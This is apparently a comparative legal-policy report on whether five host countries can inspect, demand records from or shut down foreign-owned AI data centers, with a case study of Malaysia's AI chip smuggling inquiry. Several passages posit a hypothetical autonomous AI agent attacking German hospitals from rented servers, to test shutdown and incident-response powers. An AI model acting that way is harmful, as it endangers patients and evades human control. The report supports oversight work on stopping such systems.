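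In Brazil, judges hold most of these powers. The constitution bars entry to private premises without a court order, except in cases such as a crime in progress or a disaster. The Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, requires a court order for connection logs and the content of communications, though some authorities can obtain basic subscriber details without one. Judges have shown they will issue drastic orders by blocking both WhatsApp and X nationwide. Courts keep a duty judge available outside office hours, so getting an order at night is realistic if the police or prosecutors have their evidence ready.

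### Would a foreign-owned AI campus count as critical?

The strongest administrative powers in Malaysia, Kenya and Chile depend on designation. If an American or Chinese company leased an entire campus in Johor to train models and serve customers abroad, Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) could issue it a binding directive only if the campus met the definition of critical information infrastructure.

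In Malaysia, a computer system counts as national critical information infrastructure if its disruption would harm the government's ability to function or the delivery of a service essential to the country's security, economy, public health or similar interests. On a natural reading, a data-center campus that serves only customers abroad doesn't qualify.

Data centers in Malaysia could arguably qualify as critical infrastructure under the Act. The definition includes services essential to the country's economy, the Act's list of sectors includes "information, communication and digital", and data centers make up a large share of approved investment. A designation could come quickly, because the Act sets no waiting period and the body that leads each sector only has to be satisfied that a company owns or operates critical infrastructure. But a large share of investment doesn't show that the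 economy depends on data centers' services, and a company facing closure would have good reason to contest the designation in court.

Co-location adds another difficulty because designation applies to the owner or operator of the computer system, who may not operate the building. If a bank rents a few racks, the government could designate the bank, but a directive to the bank wouldn't cover the AI chips in the next hall. The building's operator might qualify for designation because of the computers that control power and cooling, since the Act covers industrial control systems as well as servers. NACSA could then give orders to the operator, which could cut power to the hall.

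Even designating a data center as critical information infrastructure might not be enough to permit the directive. Malaysia's Act allows it after an incident "in respect of" such infrastructure. That condition is clearly met if an attacker breaks into a designated campus. It is less clearly met if a tenant uses its own servers there to attack a hospital in Germany, because the harmed infrastructure is German and the tenant was entitled to use the servers. A court might still find that the incident concerned the campus, but an official who had to decide quickly could not be sure of that.

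Kenya's criteria are looser. The director must designate a system if its disruption would have "an adverse effect on the economy", and the criteria don't specify how large the effect must be. A big data-center campus would probably qualify. After designating a system, the director has seven days under the 2024 regulations to notify the owner and another 30 to issue directives. The director could move faster, but designation during an incident would still leave little time for the other steps. Kenya would do better to decide whether large AI sites are critical while they are under construction.

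Indonesia's test, like Malaysia's, is based on serious harm to public services, security or the national economy. Chile's law makes it easier to include a data center because its list of essential services explicitly includes digital infrastructure. But an operator can be classified as vitally important only if its failure would also significantly affect public order, essential services or the functions of the state. A data center with only foreign customers might therefore have the basic duties but not the heavier ones.

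Governments could fix this by regulating all large data centers, regardless of who depends on them. Singapore took a step in that direction in 2024, when it brought major providers of cloud and data-center services under its cybersecurity law as "foundational digital infrastructure". A host country could combine a similar category with a size threshold in megawatts. In Malaysia, the minister can add sectors to the Act's list by order, but changing the Act's definition of critical infrastructure would require an amendment.

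### Emergency powers and their cost

When no specific power applies, a government can turn to emergency law. Malaysia's constitution allows the king to proclaim an emergency and issue ordinances with the force of law, and it bars courts from reviewing the proclamation. The National Security Council Act 2016 also provides for "security areas", where officers can search without a warrant and temporarily take possession of buildings. The government could use powers like these to legally close almost any data center.

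The other countries have more safeguards. A state of emergency in Kenya lasts at most 14 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and the Supreme Court can rule on whether it is valid. In Chile, the president can requisition property during a state of catastrophe, with compensation. Brazil's constitution has the simplest rule for a single building, which lets the authorities use private property when public danger is imminent and compensate the owner afterward for any damage. This provision doesn't require a national emergency, but it is debatable whether "use" includes switching off servers.

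These powers have a poor reputation, with some justification. In 2021, Malaysia's government used a pandemic emergency to suspend parliament and issue an ordinance against "fake news". It later clashed publicly with the king over how it had revoked the emergency ordinances. Indonesia slowed and then cut mobile internet in Papua during unrest in 2019. A Jakarta court ruled the following year that this was unlawful, too late to help the people who had been cut off.

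Litigation can also leave ordinary powers uncertain for years. The Bloggers Association of Kenya challenged 26 provisions of the 2018 cybercrime law. The Court of Appeal did not rule until March 2026, when it struck down the "fake news" sections and upheld others, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026).

If a government has only very broad powers, ministers could reasonably hesitate for hours when the evidence is weak, because proclaiming an emergency over a problem with one company's servers would alarm investors and the public. A narrower law would be easier to use. For example, it could let a named official order a site or a single hall to stop for 48 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act at night, and there would still be the judicial oversight that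 the Kenyan court found missing.

### A power on paper and a power in practice

A statute can authorize a shutdown that nobody is ready to carry out. Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, not just the use of a technical device such as a switch. He says the law has to specify what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

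His simplest example is the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. If people can fail to press a marked button that they all have the authority to use, an official could easily fail to act when the statute is ambiguous and few colleagues understand the AI system.

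Kenyan law gives the director power to secure critical infrastructure but doesn't define the evidence required or the steps permitted. It also doesn't require data centers to keep a way of stopping individual tenants. Perez recommends imposing that duty at every site where an autonomous AI system can be halted. Perez also recommends emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level and enforceable access to the evidence for supervisors.

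South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, by contrast, provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, as Perez notes. A separate law on information networks allows the operator of a shared data center to suspend service to a customer, in line with its terms of service, if a fault in the customer's systems threatens serious disruption to others. The operator can also do so if the science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency requests it after a major intrusion. The operator must tell the customer why and for how long, and restore service once the cause is gone.

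That law was written for ordinary cyberattacks and permits but does not require the operator to act, so it is not a complete answer to rogue AI. But it specifies who can request a suspension, what justifies the request and when the suspension ends. None of the five host states appears to have a rule as specific. None of the AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, including the Korean ones, fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

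In May 2026 President Ruto signed the order establishing Kenya's new cybersecurity agency (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Agency Order, 2026*). He issued it under the State Corporations Act (ITWeb Africa, *Kenya approves national cyber security agency*). The agency is to audit and certify designated critical infrastructure, run the national cybersecurity operations center and coordinate responses to serious attacks (HapaKenya, *All you need to know about the new National Cybersecurity Agency*, 2026), but none of these functions is a power to shut down a private company's servers.

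Kenya's national cybersecurity agency still had to appoint leaders and staff its operations centers when parliament approved it, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya clears national cybersecurity agency to strengthen digital defences*. It therefore had legal authority but may have had no staff to answer calls. Malaysia's NACSA is further along and has administered its Act for more than two years. The Act allows it to run exercises that test designated companies, but a site outside the designation system wouldn't have to take part.

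Kenya has made progress on procedure in criminal cases. In September 2026 prosecutors and police published the *Rapid Reference Guide on Investigation and Prosecution of Offences* (2026) by the Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions (ODPP), which sets out the legal elements and evidence that each cybercrime charge requires. The guide should help officers prepare a warrant application that a judge will grant. An equivalent for emergencies would cost far less than a new agency. It could be short, with a draft application under section 46A, a list of duty judges and the evidence needed to justify a stop.

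### Investors' rights and immunity for foreign data

Foreign owners may have legal rights beyond those in national law. Investment treaties typically require fair treatment and compensation for expropriation, and many let a company bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of a local court. Malaysia and Chile belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which allows such claims. DayOne, which is based in Singapore, could in principle bring one against Malaysia.

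A foreign investor's claim over a short, justified shutdown would probably fail. The CPTPP lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. It also treats non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare as indirect expropriation only in rare cases. A claim would be more likely to succeed if the government closed one foreign company's campus for months, offered little evidence and let a local competitor next door keep operating.

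Older treaties are less predictable. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, American investors challenged its emergency measures under the same treaty. The tribunal in the CMS case rejected Argentina's defense of necessity, but the tribunal in the LG&E case accepted it for part of the crisis. Kenya fared better in 2020, when a tribunal dismissed a claim by WalAm Energy, an American company that had lost its license to explore for geothermal energy.

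Host states differ in their exposure to investment-treaty claims. Indonesia began ending many of its older investment treaties in 2014, though it has signed new ones. Brazil's investment agreements leave disputes to the two governments, so a company can't bring a claim itself. A tribunal usually awards money years later and can't keep a data center running during an emergency. The treaties matter mainly because a minister who fears a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars may wait too long to order a shutdown.

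Contracts with the state can create a similar fear. Argentina's incentive scheme for large investments promises investors 30 years of stability in tax, customs and currency rules, as well as access to international arbitration. The scheme doesn't prohibit an emergency shutdown, but an investor could use arbitration to claim that the government went too far. Depending on the terms, the payment commitment that Microsoft and G42 sought for Olkaria might have required Kenya's government to pay for machines it had ordered to stop.

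Contracts could also solve part of the problem. A government that grants land, tax relief or a power connection can require the operator to accept temporary emergency stops without compensation if officials act in good faith. The operator could pass the same condition on to its tenants. For a new site, this may be quicker than waiting for legislation, and the investor would know about the risk before building.

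Immunity would be a much more serious obstacle than a claim for damages. Some governments have considered or adopted "data embassies", in which data on servers abroad stays under the law of its home country. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg protects copies of Estonian government data stored there. Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers in a 2018 decree that applies foreign law to foreign customers' data in its data centers. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would go further and let foreign governments operate data centers on Saudi territory with privileges similar to an embassy's.

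Immunity from entry makes sense for a backup of Estonia's land registry, but if it covered a hall full of AI chips, the host state could need a foreign government's permission to enter in an emergency. None of the five host states appears to have adopted a law granting such immunity to commercial AI sites, but countries competing for investment may find the idea attractive. A host state could protect the confidentiality of foreign data and still keep the right to cut power, since an official doesn't have to read any data to switch off a server. Any immunity agreement would need to state that exception explicitly.

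### The four answers by country

| Country | Who may enter | Who may demand records | Who may order computing to stop | Must a court agree first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Police and authorized officers | NACSA's chief executive, from anyone | NACSA, for designated entities; the king or an authorized minister, for communications licensees in an emergency | For entry, usually, with an exception for urgency; not for records or either kind of stop order |
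| Indonesia | Police | Supervising ministries and law enforcement | No clear power over a private site; the government may order "certain actions" | For entry, normally, with an exception for urgency; for some police data requests; generally not for ministries |
| Kenya | Police and authorized persons; auditors at designated sites | Police, by notice for traffic data and by court order for the rest | A court under section 46A; the committee's director may "secure" critical infrastructure | Yes for most entry, subscriber data and closure; no for traffic data or the director's steps |
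| Chile | Police and prosecutors; ANCI for compliance checks | ANCI, from providers of essential services | ANCI may instruct regulated companies; vital operators must restrict their own systems if necessary | For criminal searches and apparently for access to networks over a company's objection; not for ANCI's information requests |
| Brazil | Police; Anatel may inspect the companies it regulates | Courts; some authorities for basic subscriber details | Courts; no general cybersecurity regulator has the power | Yes for most entry, logs and stop orders, with exceptions such as a crime in progress |

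## A test of inspection: Malaysia's AI chip investigation

Malaysian authorities have spent more than a year and a half investigating whether smugglers use the country to send restricted AI chips to China. In November 2026, public attention turned to one data-center tenant, Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The case is the best available record of Malaysian officials inspecting AI hardware inside data centers.

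Megaspeed is suspected of shipping chips to China and, separately, of letting Chinese customers use its chips remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) includes Megaspeed among the Southeast Asian companies that offer Chinese clients remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, an arrangement US authorities are trying to curb. Malaysian law requires a permit to send American AI chips out of the country but apparently does not prohibit renting them to customers in China.

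As of early December 2026, no government had publicly established that Megaspeed or Speedmatrix diverted any chips. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously. AsiaOne reports that its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny" and would show through concrete actions that it complied with US law.

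### The police inquiry, the permit and the airport seizures

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025, after the United States alleged that chips were passing illegally through the country. The inquiry covers alleged proxy companies, illicit purchases and Malaysia's possible role as a transit point, as Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail described in AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) leads it, and the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and Customs are also involved. Police pass their findings to MITI, which is also responsible for replying to the American complaint because it came through the ministry.

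Since July 2025, companies have needed a MITI permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips, or to move them through Malaysia to another country. Giving Customs false information about such goods is a separate offense under the Customs Act 1967. The permit rule doesn't cover imports, and it may be of little use against shipments that left before July 2025. For those, investigators would need to show that the sender broke some other rule.

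Customs has the clearest results. In June 2026 it announced the seizure of 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone found another 30 servers, also falsely declared, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). They were being shipped from one Asian country to another, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Customs wouldn't name either country. It called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

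Customs links at least five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures totaling more than 100 million ringgit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Customs has not publicly connected any of the cases to Megaspeed.

The two seizures show that Malaysian officers can find and stop AI servers in a mislabeled shipment, but nobody outside the syndicate knows how many shipments got through. The seized servers were worth about $25 million in total, while an 18-megawatt data hall could hold roughly $680 million of equipment at Epoch AI's estimated costs.

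A border inspection is also easier than a data-center inspection. The goods are already in a customs area, and officers don't have to understand what the servers are for, because a false declaration is an offense whoever the final user is.

### The conflicting statements of November 2026

New allegations about Megaspeed surfaced over the weekend of November 7. Teoh reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 10 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On November 12 he said the government had no plans to open an investigation. He added that he could not see what law would apply if the company was buying chips for its own use in data centers.

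His ministry took a different tone the next day, saying it was working with Customs to determine whether chips the companies had imported had since left the country and, if so, whether the shipments were legal. MITI also denied ever clearing Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry promised independent checks based on the available evidence and warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies.

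Also on November 13, Johari said Malaysia was ready to facilitate any formal request to investigate Speedmatrix (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.

On November 14 Saifuddin said police had been investigating since April 2025. He declined to say whether they had found evidence for the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

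These statements conflict less than they seem to. Johari's remark about the law was conditional. A company that imports chips, installs them in Malaysia and keeps them there breaks no permit rule, so he was probably right about that case. But officials still had to find out whether the chips had stayed in Malaysia. Saifuddin described an inquiry into diversion through Malaysia in general and did not say that Speedmatrix was its target. An American complaint might also not count as a "formal request", which could mean something like a request for legal assistance in a criminal case.

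Johari cited the lack of credible evidence or a foreign request as the reason for not investigating Speedmatrix, yet his own ministry was leading a 19-month-old inquiry into the same kind of allegation, prompted by an American complaint. He may have been drawing a narrow distinction or protecting a confidential investigation, or perhaps nobody had briefed him. A foreign official asking who was handling the matter would have heard different answers on November 12 and November 14.

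The check with Customs was still under way on November 19, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026). MITI does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

### What a verification visit can establish

MITI denies having cleared anyone through what it calls "verification visits" to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant. The ministry says such visits are part of its "regular monitoring of the data centre sector" and do not mean that a company has been cleared (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

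Ministry officials can apparently enter these buildings without a police raid. The ministry doesn't seem to have published the number or dates of the visits, what officials checked, or what legal authority they relied on. They may have entered by invitation, which works well for routine monitoring but might not if a tenant had something to hide.

A careful visit could establish whether a tenant's chips are still there. A tenant leasing 18 megawatts might have 8,000 to 14,000 chips, or 1,000 to 1,750 servers at eight chips each. A small team could probably count that many in a day. But a server case might be empty or contain older chips, so officials would also have to open some of the servers or read the chips' serial numbers electronically.

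They wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose officials have a complete list of the serial numbers a tenant imported, pick some at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, checking a sample of 29 would give officials a 95% chance of noticing. If only 1% were missing, they would need to check nearly 300, which they could do in a day or two. The check works only if the tenant doesn't learn in advance which chips they will ask for.

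Getting the list is the hard part. Import declarations may not include serial numbers, and the tenant's own inventory is a poor check on the tenant. Nvidia or the company that built the servers would have better records. On November 30 Johari urged Nvidia to be more transparent about the companies that buy its products, which he said was essential to enforcing Malaysia's rules, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). His appeal suggests that the ministry lacked some of the sales records it wanted.

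Officials visiting a data center can't tell who uses its chips remotely, because the hall looks the same whether the customer is in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur. To find out, they would need the tenant's account and billing records, and perhaps its network logs. Even those might lead only to a reseller or to an address that hides the user's location. A perfect count of the chips could therefore disprove the suspicion that they had gone to China, but it wouldn't show whether Chinese users were reaching them remotely.

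A count also stops being reliable as soon as chips can be trucked in or out. Officials could return without notice, or put numbered seals on the server racks and check them later. Malaysia's proposed disclosure law would give them declared chip numbers to compare with what they find.

Indonesia provides a rare example of a search that produced a result. Earlier in 2026, police there searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that police found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no GPUs. The account comes from one senior official who was not authorized to speak, and the police declined to discuss the case.

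The same official said most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed companies was probably shipped to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it then went to China. The empty racks are consistent with that theory but don't prove it. They suggest only that nobody had installed chips in them, so the chips could have gone to another site or never reached Indonesia.

Even finding the subsidiary took some work. Its listed address was an office building in South Jakarta, but Soeriaatmadja found that the company wasn't on the building's tenant list. It was using the office of another data-center company, whose staff said that Megaspeed also rented space at an industrial estate in West Java. Government inspectors who relied on the company register would have gone to the South Jakarta address.

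### The blacklist and the end of the lease

The first formal penalty came from the US Commerce Department, which added Megaspeed to its Entity List on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies, including Speedmatrix, and the department will presume that it should refuse any license application to supply them. In the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but does not say that a diversion occurred.

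Being on the list makes it very hard for Speedmatrix to buy more American chips, but it does not remove or switch off the ones it already has. Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although MITI expects companies to take them into account. On November 30, Johari advised data-center operators to avoid dealing with the seven companies, but he did not order anyone to evict them.

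The closest thing to a shutdown came from DayOne, the landlord, which leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. DayOne began contacting its lenders on November 24 and told them it was moving to end the lease, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that Malaysiakini summarizes. It had strong reasons to act quickly, since it had just doubled its bank financing in Johor and was considering a share offering in the United States. As of December 3 it was still moving to terminate the lease, and there was no report that the servers had stopped running or left the building.

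Ending the lease may make the chips harder to track. Speedmatrix owns its servers, so it could move them elsewhere or try to sell them. It would need a permit to send the chips abroad, but apparently not to truck them to a smaller data center near Kuala Lumpur. To track the chips, MITI should count them and record their serial numbers before they leave DayOne's hall.

The wider market reacted before the US listing. Teoh reports that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian projects were paused, and that bankers expected the pause to last up to six months. Shares in YTL Power, whose parent YTL is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost about an eighth of their value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of November 10 as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. That loss was about 110 times the value of the servers Customs found in October. These figures would give a minister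 good reason to speak cautiously, and perhaps to hope that there was nothing to investigate.

### How much the case says about an emergency

An emergency would expose some of the same weaknesses. At least six public bodies are involved in the chip inquiry, and two ministers described its status differently in the same week. Involving several agencies is reasonable in a smuggling case, since the tax authority can trace the money and Customs the shipments, but during an attack someone has to make decisions within hours.

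The National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) may not be involved, although it has the most useful power. It can demand information from anyone without a court order, but Saifuddin's list did not include it. This may be proper, because NACSA can ask only for information relevant to its cybersecurity duties, and smuggling is a trade offense. In a cyberattack, NACSA would have a much stronger claim to the tenant's records, but MITI would have the experience of visiting the halls.

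The governments and the company involved also depended on one another for information. Malaysia said it had received no formal foreign request. Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts during their own inquiry in 2025, according to Teoh. Malaysia then asked Nvidia for more openness. Indonesia's police, who had a request from the FBI, did carry out a search. This suggests that Washington could have tested Malaysia's willingness to search by making a request, though one comparison doesn't prove that a request would have led to a search there.

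Nineteen months after the police began investigating, the public still doesn't know whether they found anything, while DayOne was calling its lenders within about a day of the US listing. The two timelines are not quite comparable. DayOne only had to decide that a customer was bad for business, whereas investigators have to trace shipments through several countries and prove an offense. Investigators may also keep quiet to avoid warning suspects.

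The slow pace of the chip inquiry is weak evidence that Malaysia would be slow to stop an attack by an AI agent. The chip controls mainly serve American security interests, and enforcing them puts Malaysian investment at risk. Ministers would have much more reason to act if an agent in Johor were attacking hospitals, some of them perhaps Malaysian, and they wouldn't have to prove what had happened to a shipment in 2024.

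The missing information is a more serious warning, because even a determined minister would have no list of end users and might have no reliable count of the chips in a data hall. The visits were also an easy test of access, since no tenant is known to have refused one. MITI could run a harder test at almost no cost by calling an operator unannounced one evening, asking who rents a particular hall and who that tenant's largest customers are, and timing the answers.

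## What national incident-response teams can do

A foreign company that traced an attack to a building in Johor would probably contact Malaysia's national incident-response team (CSIRT), whose contact details are public, rather than the trade ministry. Staff at these teams can usually read a server log and know people at the banks, telecom operators and ministries, but in most countries they can't order a private company to do anything.

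### The path of one warning

Suppose an AI agent is breaking into hospitals in Germany from rented servers in the 40-megawatt building in southern Malaysia. A warning could reach the Malaysian authorities from inside the building or from Germany.

On paper, Malaysia's cybersecurity agency, NACSA, should learn quickly of incidents at designated critical infrastructure. Malaysia's *Cyber Security (Notification of Cyber Security Incident) Regulations 2024* require the company running the infrastructure to give electronic notice as soon as it learns that an incident has happened or might have. The notice goes to both NACSA's chief executive and the body that leads the company's sector, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Cyber Security Act 2024 and subsidiary regulations*. Within six hours, the company must describe the incident, its severity and how it was discovered. It has 14 days from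 the first notice to report the impact and the action it took in response, according to ASEAN Briefing's *Malaysia’s Cyber Security Act 2024*.

These deadlines start only when the company knows of an incident, and the rule covers incidents affecting its own designated systems. The cloud company in the building may not be designated. Even if it is, it may see nothing to report, because its servers are working normally for a paying customer.

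The first warning is therefore more likely to come from Germany. The hospitals would tell the German national team, which would find the attacking servers' IP addresses in the hospitals' logs. Public registries show which organization holds each block of addresses and give an email address for complaints. The German team could email that address and also alert Malaysia, in case nobody reads the mailbox at night.

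Malaysia has two bodies that take incident reports, NACSA and MyCERT. MyCERT is a response team that has taken reports from the public and from companies since 1997, and it belongs to CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government-owned company. An analyst at MyCERT would have to judge whether the German report was credible. The analyst would check whether the times in the logs match, and whether the Malaysian address is the true source or somebody in a third country is relaying traffic through it.

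If MyCERT confirmed the report, it could send the evidence to the cloud company and ask it to suspend the account. A reputable company might well agree within an hour or two, because its terms of service forbid attacks. If the company refused or didn't answer, MyCERT would have to hand the case to the police, the communications regulator or NACSA, whose powers to order an end to the attack depend on designation and licensing.

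A good argument for keeping response teams advisory is that companies may report mistakes more readily to a team that can't fine them, and early reports are very useful. But an advisory team relies on companies to cooperate, and a company that deliberately runs a dangerous agent won't.

Chile has gone further than the others in backing its team with enforcement powers. Its national CSIRT sits inside the cybersecurity agency ANCI, which gets its powers from the *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024) of Chile's Ministerio del Interior y Seguridad Pública. In a significant incident, ANCI's director can email a demand for access to a provider's networks if that access is indispensable to managing the incident. If a private company objects, ANCI needs permission from one of two Santiago appeal judges, whom the court's president draws by lot each year. Every day and hour counts as working time for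 the application. The judge must hear both sides as soon as possible, and any appeal goes on the next day's court list, even if that day is a holiday.

The same procedure applies when ANCI requires a company to restrict the use of its systems, but ANCI must then act jointly with the sector's regulator. This power is closer to a stop order than any the other four national teams have. A company that contested the requirement could probably still delay it by a day or so. The law also bars offensive operations as a response, so the Chilean team could not break into an attacker's servers to disable them.

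### Whom the five teams serve, and who must report

The national reporting duties covered here may depend on a data center's designation, the type of service or whether the site holds personal data, but none depends on who owns the data center. The Indonesian and Brazilian entries below describe the rules at the end of 2025.

| Country | Team and parent body | Whom it serves | Deadline for reports | Must a foreign-owned data center report? |
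|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | NACSA, in the Prime Minister's Department; MyCERT, in a government-owned company | NACSA: government and designated companies; MyCERT: companies and the public | Immediately; details in 6 hours, more in 14 days | Only if designated |
| Indonesia | National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), which answers to the president | Mainly government and vital infrastructure | 24 hours for vital infrastructure | Only if designated, apart from a general duty to report serious failures that others cause |
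| Kenya | KE-CIRT/CC, at the Communications Authority; a separate national committee | Public and private sectors | 24 hours | Probably, even if not designated |
| Brazil | CERT.br, in the non-profit that manages .br domains; CTIR Gov, in the presidency | CERT.br: networks using Brazilian internet resources; CTIR Gov: federal bodies | No general deadline | No, unless a sector or privacy rule applies |
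| Chile | National CSIRT, within ANCI, under the public security ministry | Government and essential services | 3 hours, then 72 hours (24 in some cases), then 15 days | Yes, if the incident is significant |

Chile has the broadest clear duty to report incidents. As a provider of an essential service, a data-center company must report significant incidents whether or not ANCI has designated it. The duty took effect on March 1, 2025, according to Chambers' *Law No. 21,663 on Cybersecurity Comes into Effect*. The company must send an early alert within three hours and an assessment within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it is an operator of vital importance and its essential service is disrupted.

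ECIJA's *ANCI publishes final list of Operators of Vital Importance* (2025) reports that ANCI considered 1,712 organizations for its first list and chose 915, including 413 that provide digital infrastructure, digital services or IT services. Another 239 joined the list in July 2026, according to Carey's *ANCI aprueba la nómina definitiva de Operadores de Importancia Vital* (2026).

In its resolution on the first list, ANCI (2025) says it weighed how many people an interruption would hurt, whether other providers could take over, whether other essential services depended on the company, and the company's role in the economy and society. A data-center campus with only foreign customers would rate low on most of these criteria.

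The definition of a significant incident also focuses on victims. The Chilean law counts an incident as significant if it could interrupt an essential service or harm people's health, or if it affects systems that hold personal data. ANCI's guidance for companies has a wider list, which includes using or entering a network without authorization. An agent that had hijacked a Chilean server would clearly fit. An agent running with permission on its owner's Chilean servers while attacking hospitals in Germany fits less well, because the harm to people's health is abroad and nothing at the Chilean site has failed.

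Kenya's law is better suited to an AI emergency on this point. Section 40 of the 2018 cybercrime act requires anyone who operates a computer system, public or private, to report within 24 hours any attack that disrupts another system. Read literally, this covers a data-center operator who knows that a tenant is attacking someone else. The maximum fine for failing to report is only 200,000 shillings (about $1,500), although a court can also imprison the offender for up to two years.

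Kenya's 2024 regulations place further duties on designated sites. Each must run its own cybersecurity operations center and report every incident within 24 hours to its sector's center, which is normally housed at the sector's regulator. The sector center reports to a national center, the national center to a committee, and the committee to the National Security Council. The government also requires designated sites to send real-time information directly to the national center, so the national center need not wait for the sector center's report to learn of an incident. A decision by the committee might take longer, since it needs a quorum of six members.

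It is less clear whom a foreign caller should ring in Nairobi. KE-CIRT/CC, which dates from 2014, coordinates the national response with staff from the Communications Authority and law enforcement agencies, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Cyber Security Report Q3 2024-2025* (2025). But the Government of Kenya's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* names a separate committee as the authority for "all cybersecurity matters", and that committee coordinates 11 agencies, the University of Washington's *Cybersecurity Profile 2025 Kenya* notes. Kenya's new cybersecurity agency also has a coordinating role. Any of the three might well forward a warning correctly, but the caller would lose time if each assumed that another was handling it.

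Brazil's CERT.br serves any network that uses IP addresses allocated to Brazil or a .br domain. A cloud company could run servers in São Paulo on addresses registered in the United States, and a report about them might never go to CERT.br. Reporting to the team is voluntary, though banks and telecom operators have duties to their own regulators. CTIR Gov coordinates the response to incidents in the federal government.

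In Indonesia, BSSN's 24-hour reporting rule covers vital infrastructure. Other operators must report serious failures caused by outsiders to the police and the relevant ministry "at the first opportunity", which leaves room for delay. This requirement is also aimed at operators that have been attacked rather than tenants that launch attacks.

Privacy laws also require organizations to report serious breaches of personal data, within 72 hours in Malaysia, Indonesia and Kenya and within three working days in Brazil. These duties may well apply to a foreign cloud company. But the reports go to a privacy regulator, and the theft of an AI model's weights might not involve personal data.

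The teams' sizes are hard to compare because most teams sit inside larger bodies whose staffing figures don't separate incident handlers from other employees. More is known about who pays for them. In Kenya, the sector's regulator pays for the sector center, and the owner of a designated site pays for that site's center. CERT.br is funded by domain-registration fees, which protects it from federal budget cuts. Chile's law commits ANCI to giving victims technical help only when its staff, equipment and money allow.

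Chile's cybersecurity agency, ANCI, received 566 reports of significant incidents between January and October 15, 2026, or about two a day, compared with 213 in all of 2025, according to *Servicios esenciales bajo ciberataque* (Roa Núñez, 2026). Nearly a third concerned public bodies, while reports from digital service providers rose sevenfold. Experts told Roa Núñez that organizations had become more willing to report and that the digital environment had become riskier. The legal duty to report also didn't exist for the first two months of 2025, so the increase is poor evidence of how much attacks have grown, though it suggests that companies are obeying the law.

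### How governments coped when their own systems failed

The most serious tests of incident-response teams in these countries have involved computers the government used or controlled. On June 20, 2024, ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment) became active at Indonesia's temporary national data center in Surabaya. It disrupted services at more than 200 national and local institutions and caused long queues at airport immigration desks. The attackers, a group calling itself Brain Cipher, demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay.

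The lack of backups was the larger problem. BSSN's head told parliament that 98% of the data in the Surabaya center had no backup. The communications ministry had offered optional backup space to the government agencies using the center, but many had not taken it, which the minister attributed to tight budgets. President Joko Widodo ordered an audit of government data centers, and the ministry made backups compulsory.

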